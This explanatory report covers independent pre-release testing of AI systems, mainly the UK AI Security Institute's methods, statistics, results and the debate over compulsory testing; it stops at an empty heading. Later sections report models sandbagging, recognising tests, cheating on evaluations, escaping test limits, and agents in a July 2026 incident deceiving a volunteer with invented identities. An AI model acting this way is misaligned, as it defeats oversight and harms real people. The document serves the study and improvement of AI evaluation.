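# Independent testing of AI systems before release, and the national bodies that monitor their effects

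## What testing before release is and who can carry it out

Pre-deployment testing means examining an artificial intelligence (AI) system before its developer releases it to the public or an organisation puts it into service. Testers try to find out what the system can do, where it fails, and how hard it is to make it do things its developer has tried to prevent. They examine both narrow tools, such as software that reads X-rays, and frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

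Developers routinely test their own systems, and the current policy debate is about who else should. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties organisation, set out the range of proposals in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026. They include independent audits of particular uses, private organisations that certify models, a single central testing entity, a government body that approves systems before release, and evaluators who work inside the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, are expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR. The report also notes doubts about the science and about the evaluators' independence.

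### Models and products

A model is a trained network that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A product is a model together with its instructions, filters, links to other software, and the people who use it for some purpose. Testing a model measures a general capability, such as finding flaws in computer code, while testing a product checks whether a particular tool does its job and is safe for the people who will use it.

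AI products with one narrow purpose are easier to test. Elliot Jones, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, compared them to cars in a podcast interview (Frazier, Jones and Patja, *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing*, 2024). A chest X-ray system has a known task, so a tester can run the equivalent of a crash test. A large language model can do hundreds or thousands of things, and its developer does not know who will use it or how.

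Even a narrow AI product can work well in one place and less well in another. *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) describes a study of AI devices for detecting a collapsed lung, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved. The devices were highly accurate at one clinical site but less accurate at a second, where the patients were different. Results from model tests also carry over poorly to other settings. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that fixed question sets and short trials reveal little about how a system performs in real use, or about who gains and who loses from it. A public authority that wants to know whether an AI tool is fit for a benefits office therefore needs a product test, even if someone has already tested the underlying model thoroughly.

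### Tests, audits and certificates

People in the field use terms such as "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" loosely, although the activities differ. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a survey for CDT, found that writers often treat the three as the same thing, and Jones met experts who disagreed about whether an audit is a kind of evaluation or the reverse.

A test produces a measurement, and someone then has to decide whether the result is good enough. The simplest test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. At the other extreme, an expert may spend ten hours with a model to see what it does.

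An audit checks claims and conduct against a standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define a frontier AI audit as one in which an outsider uses non-public information to rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices. The auditor might confirm how much computation went into training a model, read records of safety decisions and interview staff. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible and placed the best existing work at the lowest. Their example was a review of Anthropic's own report on sabotage risk by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models.

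*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more narrowly, to mean an examination of a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment. Its term "assurance" also covers how people built the system and continues throughout the system's life. If a law requires an audit but defines it narrowly, a company can comply without much scrutiny. CDT cites a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, whose audits appear to have been too limited in scope to change what employers did.

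A certificate is a formal statement that a system meets a defined requirement, and a law can make sale conditional on it. Certification requires an agreed pass mark and tests reliable enough to show that a system meets it. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, said in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for independent tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

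### Four kinds of tester

**The developer** knows the system best, can start earliest and has complete access. It also profits from release. Brundage and colleagues say this puts pressure on a company's safety staff to narrow the scope of their tests or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead, and that close-knit teams tend to talk themselves out of doubts. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning of what can happen when a regulator lets a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. A more mundane problem with benchmarks is that a developer that picks the questions also has the answers.

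**A firm the developer pays** brings its own methods and some distance from the developer. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors payment, in money or in credits for using its models, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the findings. This removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable report, but a firm that wants to be hired again still has a reason to give one. Financial auditing has the same weakness, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

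**A licensed private evaluator** also works for a fee, but needs permission from a public authority, or from a body the authority recognises. The risk of losing that permission gives the evaluator a reason not to be lax. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Who chooses the evaluator and who pays depend on the licensing rules.

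**A public body** needs no fee from the developer and can use secret intelligence about threats. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can recruit enough specialists or keep pace with the industry, and they would rather not concentrate oversight in one institution. They prefer private auditors under public supervision.

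Some testers fall between these types. METR is funded by donations and holds no licence, but its evaluations rely on developers giving it access to their models and letting it use them for free.

### What an outside tester still needs from the developer

Bogen judges a tester's independence by whether the developer controls which systems the tester examines, what questions the tester may ask, and what happens to the findings. A tester with no legal tie to the developer can still be under its control in all three ways.

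Developers can influence evaluators most obviously through access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out of a pilot exercise with several companies, is unusually frank that METR's work depends on good relations with developers. This dependence shaped the design of the exercise, which offered companies a "silent exit". It also led METR to set a fairly high bar for contesting the redactions companies asked for and, in some cases, to hold back an unflattering claim. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that evaluators' own independence rules cannot remove the pressure that comes from hoping to be invited back.

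Public bodies face a similar problem wherever participation is voluntary. Jones pointed out that a company that volunteers its model for testing has the model's faults exposed, while a rival whose model has the same faults appears to have none because it didn't take part. This gives every company a reason not to volunteer.

Even testers who take no fee need money, because realistic tests can be expensive. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), an evaluator named Canal said that responsible work on serious unpublished software flaws would mean buying details of such flaws on the exploit market. The details of one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them.

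Assessors may also need the developer's permission to publish. OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the contract extracts the company has released require them to get its written approval before publishing research. Under one extract, the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, as is anything the assessor discovers by using them. An assessor who found something alarming in an unreleased model could not lawfully publish it under those terms without the company's consent. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and accuracy, and assessors including METR have published reports after such a review. For its own 2026 risk report, however, METR sent participants a draft a week ahead and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval.

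### Three levels of access

Testers' access can range from using a chat window to working inside the company. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels, based on how much contact testers have with the model and how much information they get about it.

| Level | What the tester can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Where it might be enough |
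|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | Minimal information | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| Partial internal access ("grey-box") | See some internal values as well, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | Substantial information | A release with a significant jump in capability |
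| Full access ("white-box") | Examine the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers set by training), and train it further | Comprehensive records, such as training data, internal test results and details of safeguards | A step change in capability, or a release decision that hangs on the result |

The level of access limits what a tester can conclude. When a model refuses a dangerous request, ordinary queries do not always show whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Testers can judge this better if they can use a version that does not refuse or see the model's reasoning, and neither requires access to the model's internals. Deeper access lets testers search for hidden capabilities more effectively, and it has become more important as models have learned to recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), an evaluation organisation, warns that a model that can both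 deceive and recognise tests could look harmless during testing and act differently in use. It concludes that outside evaluators need access to the model's internals.

Developers have reason to hesitate before giving testers access, because word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and a tester who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think much of this concern can be addressed with secure interfaces, which let testers run some analyses of a model's internals without holding a copy of it.

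Time also limits testing. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank paper, states that Apollo, METR and even CAISI lack the time and access for rigorous testing. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk staff.

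### The comparison with drug approval

Drug regulation offers one way to handle companies' self-interest when they test their own products. A company that wants to sell a new drug runs and pays for the trials, but a public authority, in the United States the FDA, judges the evidence and decides whether the drug may go on sale. Brundage and colleagues recall that approval before sale became mandatory only after a sulfanilamide medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that the thalidomide tragedy led to further requirements on whether drugs work. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider an approval regime for frontier AI.

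The analogy is weakest for a general-purpose model. A drug's maker applies to sell it for a stated condition, but nobody can list all the uses of a model, let alone run a trial for each. A drug's composition is also fixed, whereas a developer may update a model after release, connect it to web search or let customers train it further. AISI gave all of these changes as reasons to test again, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Unlike a drug, a model may also be able to detect that it is being tested. The division of labour differs too, because AISI runs tests itself, on models that companies choose to share, and does not approve or reject them for release.

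### Six questions for comparing cases

National arrangements differ so much in name and legal form that it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. **What triggers a test?** It may be a planned launch, a major update, an incident, or a compute threshold, meaning a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. Launch may come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Axios that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", and some evaluators want tests during training.
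2. **Who tests?** The answer should include who chose the tester and who pays.
3. **With what access?** Information and time count here as well as contact with the model.
4. **Who sees the result?** Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a summary or redacted version to the public.
5. **What follows?** A bad result may lead to a voluntary repair, a legal duty to make changes, a refusal of permission to sell, or nothing.
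6. **What does anyone watch afterwards?** Possibilities include repeat tests, compulsory incident reports, and a public body that collects evidence on how AI affects workers, patients or pupils.

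## The UK AI Security Institute: what a government testbed measures

AISI is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it has tested frontier models since November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. Its testbed (the staff, computers, tasks and procedures it uses to examine models) covers cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, models' ability to act on their own, the strength of developers' safeguards, and AI's influence on people.

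### One model's path through the testbed

AISI does much of its preparation before it has access to the model. It explained in 2024 that its staff write the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the results report in advance, and that research directors and outside advisers review them. AISI likens this to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing a study's plan before seeing the data. Preparing early saves time when a launch is close and leaves testers less room to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

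The developer then connects AISI to the model through an API, an interface that lets AISI's software send inputs and collect outputs. AISI asks for the version the public will get and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. It also asks to switch the surrounding filters on and off, and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. It asks the developer's engineers for their own test results and for advice on getting the best performance from the model. AISI does not always get all of this, and often has no fine-tuning access, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a December 2025 public summary of two years of results.

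AISI protects companies' secrets by giving each company and each exercise a code name and sharing information only with staff who need it. It also wants companies to guarantee that they will not log its test questions. A developer that kept the questions could train its next model on them, even by accident, which would invalidate the test.

AISI chooses tasks by working out how a capability could lead to harm. If the worry is an inexperienced attacker, for instance, the prompts should imitate one. Under the tiered testing scheme that AISI described in 2024, and called a work in progress, automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results suggest a jump in a worrying ability, specialists spend another week or two adapting the tests to the model and probing it by hand. A large jump can lead to several weeks of expert work, sometimes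 including trials with human participants. The scheme's weak point is that if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, AISI does not run the deeper ones, and it did not yet know how often that would happen.

Testers next try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. They rework the prompts and build a scaffold, software that gives the model tools and feeds the results back to it. This turns the model into an agent that can carry out many steps towards a goal. AISI then runs each task several times, usually ten in the Trends Report, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

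Some tasks are easy to grade because software can check whether the model found the right piece of text. Another language model marks open-ended answers using a rubric that experts wrote. AISI compares these automatic marks with marks from human experts to see how far it can trust the automatic ones.

AISI aims to report its results to the developer before launch. The results also go to national security partners and foreign counterparts and inform government policy, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The developer decides what to do with the findings. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2026, its researchers needed six hours to overcome the model's safeguards for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's trade-press account, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then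 made several updates, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

### The Inspect toolkit

AISI runs its tests with Inspect, a software framework it built and released as open source in April 2024. Inspect handles prompts, multi-turn conversations, tool use, and grading by another model. Shared software matters because two testers can get different scores from the same model if they use different prompts or tools.

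AISI has kept adding to it, with a library of dozens of ready-made tests and a set of tools for building sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where an agent can run without reaching other systems. Inspect Scout and Transect help people analyse transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. A tool called optstop sets how many times each task is run, continuing while the result is uncertain and stopping once the estimate has settled.

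In June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook, which documents the rest of its research software in five layers. The software can be adopted one component at a time by a single researcher or copied in full by an organisation starting from nothing. AI safety non-profits in several countries already use AISI's tools, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI also belongs to an international network of testing bodies whose members include Japan, Kenya, the European Union and the United States. The network completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026.

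### What the tasks look like and what a score means

Most of AISI's shorter cyber tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. It can reach the string only by exploiting a weakness. AISI rates each task by the experience a person would need. An apprentice has one to three years in the profession, a practitioner three to ten, and an expert at least ten. AISI also asks experts how long each task would take a skilled person, and uses these estimates to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. The time horizon is therefore not necessarily based on timed human attempts.

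The larger exercises are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a long chain of steps without help. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026 AISI noted that its ranges lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. Completing one therefore shows that a model can break into a weakly defended network, but gives little evidence of what would happen if a security team were watching.

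AISI has written more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on topics such as designing experiments and interpreting the output of scientific software. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% on the biology set and 48% on the chemistry set. AISI reports models' scores relative to these figures, which can be misleading. A model that is 60% better than the biologists has scored about 61% (1.6 × 38%) and still gets many questions wrong.

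Longer tasks ask the model to write instructions for a laboratory procedure. Two grading models score the instructions out of ten, and a score below five means an essential component is missing. AISI tested some of the instructions in a real laboratory to validate the scores. It also compared two groups of people with no scientific background. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable procedure as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 54% of the AI group did.

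Some of AISI's autonomy tasks are software engineering tasks, which it sorts by how long a human expert would need. Others are simplified versions of what a model would have to do to copy itself onto other computers, such as passing the identity checks for a financial service or buying computing power. Self-copying has no useful human baseline, so AISI scores models by the share of these tasks they complete. A high score shows that a model has some of the necessary skills, but to copy itself in the real world it would have to perform all the steps in order without anyone noticing.

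AISI measures safeguards mainly by how long a specialist needs to find an attack that works across a whole category of forbidden requests. The attack has to produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. AISI had found such an attack for every system it had tested by December 2025, so a good result means only that finding one took a long time. That time is also a poor guide to how well the safeguards would stop attackers who can reuse somebody else's attack. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated way of producing attacks that worked against the best-defended systems, which makes human effort an even less stable measure.

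AISI studies how AI systems influence people through surveys and randomised trials. In the persuasion trials, participants discuss a political issue with a model, and researchers compare the change in their views with the change in a control group, reporting the difference in percentage points. A separate test, RealityTest (June 2026), examines whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, in five languages and in both text and speech.

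### Chance and small samples

A score from a few dozen tasks is imprecise. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 tasks, or 30%. The standard error is the square root of 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 40, or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from 16% to 44%. A model that solved 16 of the 40 would score ten points higher, but the difference could easily be luck. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many tasks.

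Running the same tasks again helps less than adding new ones, because repetition doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which tasks the testers happened to write. To account for this in its Trends Report, AISI calculates a success rate for each task, such as 0.3 for three successes in ten attempts. It then calculates the standard error from the spread of those rates and the number of tasks, so ten attempts at each of 40 tasks count as 40 observations rather than 400.

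A system can pass every test and still give harmful answers after release. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get a harmful answer and fail every time. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5%, so the testers cannot confidently rule out a rate of about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives roughly the same limit. If 100,000 similar requests came in after release, a 1% rate would mean about 1,000 harmful answers. Real attackers also choose their requests deliberately and repeat the ones that work.

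Test results also depend on how testers summarise repeated runs. AISI staff explain in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* that the main statistic in their pre-deployment tests is "Pass@k", the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten. Pass@k is the right measure if an attacker can keep trying, but it is misleading if a single failure would give the attacker away. It also doesn't show how the model succeeded or whether it did anything disruptive along the way.

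### Results up to the end of 2025

The Trends Report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI pooled its results to show the overall direction and did not name the models. Many charts show the best score so far, so their lines cannot fall, even when a newer model does worse.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (late 2025) |
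| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Open-ended biology questions, relative to experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above (2025) |
| Simplified self-copying tasks completed | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Expert time to overcome safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later |

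The safeguards figures are the easiest to misread because they come from two systems in one heavily defended area. AISI found much weaker protection in other systems and for other kinds of request. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. Across the systems in a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The amount of work the developer had put into the defences mattered more. Models whose weights anyone can download were especially hard to protect, because users can easily remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair a copy already on someone else's computer.

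AISI found that larger models changed people's minds more, and that training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect than making it larger. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But AISI also found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained almost exactly as much knowledge as people who used ordinary internet search. In a separate survey of 2,028 people in Britain, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily.

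### Why weak elicitation makes a model look safer

A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have it without the testers bringing it out. Poor elicitation therefore lowers scores and makes a model look safer than it is. The error is worst when real attackers have more time, money or skill than the testers.

AISI measured part of this gap in 2025. Two weeks of work on the scaffold around one model raised its score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points, though the model itself had not changed. The improved scaffold could also reach a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens the original needed. A token is a small piece of text, and testers count tokens to measure how much work a model does.

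Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model can use on a task to control costs. Until recently the cap made little difference, because models stopped making progress early. But in March 2026 AISI found that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than before on cyber tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of solving cyber tasks that would take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance on tasks that would take a person about 14 hours. No model completed "The Last Ones" until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

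A low token cap cuts off the hardest tasks first, often the ones that matter most for safety, because long tasks use more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found that the tokens an agent needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need. A task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, an hour-long task uses millions, and a week-long task uses billions.

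A low token cap also understates how fast models are improving, because newer models gain more from a larger budget. For models released over the past year, the growth in time horizons looked about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. On a healthcare benchmark, however, every model's score stopped rising within the usual budget. The gains are largest on tasks where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

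AISI now tests at several budgets and shows how the score changes with budget. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, that score counts as a minimum. AISI is also trying to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones, which would matter a great deal for testers with less money.

Elicitation can also make a score too high. If testers adjust their scaffold on the same tasks used for the final score, they may fit it to those tasks in particular. AISI uses separate sets of tasks for adjusting the scaffold and for final scoring.

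### The models of 2026

AISI had not listed a second edition of the Trends Report among its publications by late October 2026, but its evaluations of individual models show how quickly the first edition became outdated. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones".

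AISI has also assessed models with downloadable weights. In July 2026 it and CAISI tested Kimi K3, and NIST, the US standards institute, published the results. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in "The Last Ones", compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole range in one of ten attempts. Someone could accurately describe these ten runs as 53% average progress, a 10% success rate, or a pass on a test that allows ten tries.

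The newest result, from 1 December 2026, is on a much harder range called Zero Energy. AISI built it in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence authority. It has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and its designers did not plant a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

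GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes are convincing evidence of the ability, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty. The test conditions matter more than the sample size. AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards off, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the model a head start. Members of the public using the released model would face its safeguards, and a real company might notice the attack. The NCSC nevertheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

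AISI's biology work has moved towards testing possible protections. In October 2026 AISI reported on biological models whose developers had left dangerous material out of the training data. Leaving it out worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but further training could undo the protection. In another study AISI tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools offers less protection.

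### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could undermine all of these results. In particular, a model might sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse than it could.

AISI confirmed that models can subtly sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, when instructed to, and that even models several generations behind the frontier can do so. To look for sandbagging without instructions, AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests. It found no case in which a model wrote about intending to underperform, though in a few cases models noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 2,700 transcripts would put the true rate below about 0.1%, but only if the monitor missed nothing and models wrote their intentions down. AISI accepts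 that models could have been sandbagging in ways its monitor could not detect.

AISI has tried two main countermeasures. One is a monitor that reads a model's answers and its written reasoning. The other is a probe, a small program trained to spot signs of deception in the model's internal activity. On small models, the probes worked well for tasks of all difficulties, while the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated job. Detection is difficult partly because an honest mistake looks much like a deliberate one, and models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks. Probes also require access to the model's internals.

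Testers can also try to remove clues from the test environment, but this is hard to do thoroughly. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's pre-deployment tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

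### Cheating and the July 2026 incident

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, which is the opposite effect from sandbagging. AISI counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks a stated rule to reach the goal by a shortcut. Examples include looking up the solution online and attacking the test software. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, found that every model it had examined for this behaviour had attempted to cheat.

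*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs for each model. With samples of that size, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the gap between GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) could well be chance. AISI treats all the rates as minimums because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

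When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI therefore has people review the transcripts for every capability result it publishes. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. That claim depends on reviewers recognising shortcuts, which may become harder to spot. Reviewing transcripts also takes time, which is scarce before a launch.

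AISI discovered a more serious problem on 28 July 2026, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published the following month, explains that it had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. It had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to give the agents what a capable human attacker has. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

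AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted limits, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and it had no monitoring designed to follow the test in real time. It could not establish how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional, so the incident does not clearly show how the same model would behave in ordinary use.

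The episode showed that giving an agent an attacker's tools makes a test more realistic but also lets the agent do real damage. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and changed how it designs evaluations, and was able to resume most of its testing.

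### What AISI publishes and what it cannot see

AISI names the models in its 2026 cyber evaluations, though not in the Trends Report, and publishes many of its methods and much of its software. It withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks because they could help someone cause harm, and it does not show developers its full methods. In 2024 it was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touch on national security. These precautions are reasonable, but outsiders cannot repeat some of the most important tests and have to trust AISI's account of them.

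AISI acknowledges that success on a controlled task may not carry over to the real world, where cost, delays and practical obstacles get in the way. It also says it may have tested a model with different safeguards from those on the public version. It thinks it may be underestimating what models can do, especially when a determined attacker uses them, because it doesn't always build a custom scaffold for each model or give the model as much computation as it could use.

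In October 2026 AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, guidance on gaps in current practice. It warned that progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems, and that risks now emerge during development itself. AISI set out the technical practices and controls it considers most urgent and offered to develop them with the companies. It said it was not seeking to impose requirements, though the work could later inform formal technical standards.

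## Proposals to make testing compulsory in Britain and Australia

Britain and Australia each have a public institute that tests AI, but most of the leading developers are based elsewhere, so the institutes mostly have to ask foreign companies to let them examine frontier models before release. In the second half of 2026 politicians in both countries argued over whether to make this testing a legal requirement. By early December the Australian government had promised a law, the British government had rejected one, and neither had put a bill before its parliament.

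### Britain's pledges of 2023 and the bill that never came

Britain's voluntary system dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed there to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The pledge did not define how much access testers would get, and a company that broke it faced no penalty. In April 2024, Politico reported that several of the companies had not yet let Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) test a model before launch.

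In August 2023, before the summit, the Commons technology committee recommended a "tightly focused" AI law, to be announced in that November's King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned legislation. The committee warned that an election would otherwise delay any such law until the end of 2025, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The government did not follow the recommendation.

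Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a law would make the voluntary testing agreements binding. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, describes a bill that officials were drafting to deal with risks to public safety from frontier AI while supporting economic growth. The institute thought that advances in frontier AI might call for a more central approach. It also said that many existing regulators lacked the resources, powers and expertise to deal fully with bias, privacy and misinformation. Ministers kept postponing the bill, and the plan lapsed while Keir Starmer was prime minister.

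### How the question came back in 2026

In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a regulator that could compel developers to give access to their models and could set conditions on release. Short of a ban, a regulator might, for example, require a particular filter or limit the launch to vetted customers at first.

That same month, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about the incident (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough.

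Ten days later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Its chapter on problems with existing protections discusses pre-market evaluation and testing by regulators. The committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Such a body would cover much more than frontier models, because the supply chain runs from the developer of a model to the council or employer that uses a product built on it.

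Others in Parliament opposed any new body. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, told a Lords debate in June that existing regulators should apply a set of common principles, balanced against their duties to support growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This approach works reasonably well for a product with an obvious regulator, such as a diagnostic tool, but less well for a general-purpose model before launch, because it does not yet belong to any sector.

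In the autumn, ministers were still struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, wrote that AISI kept Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but was in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew.

On 13 October the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. After that it heard from AISI and senior officials. In its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee also promised to compare the protections proposed in the Cyber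 Security and Resilience Bill with the evidence it heard, including on companies' safety testing and incident reporting.

### What the Commons committee found missing

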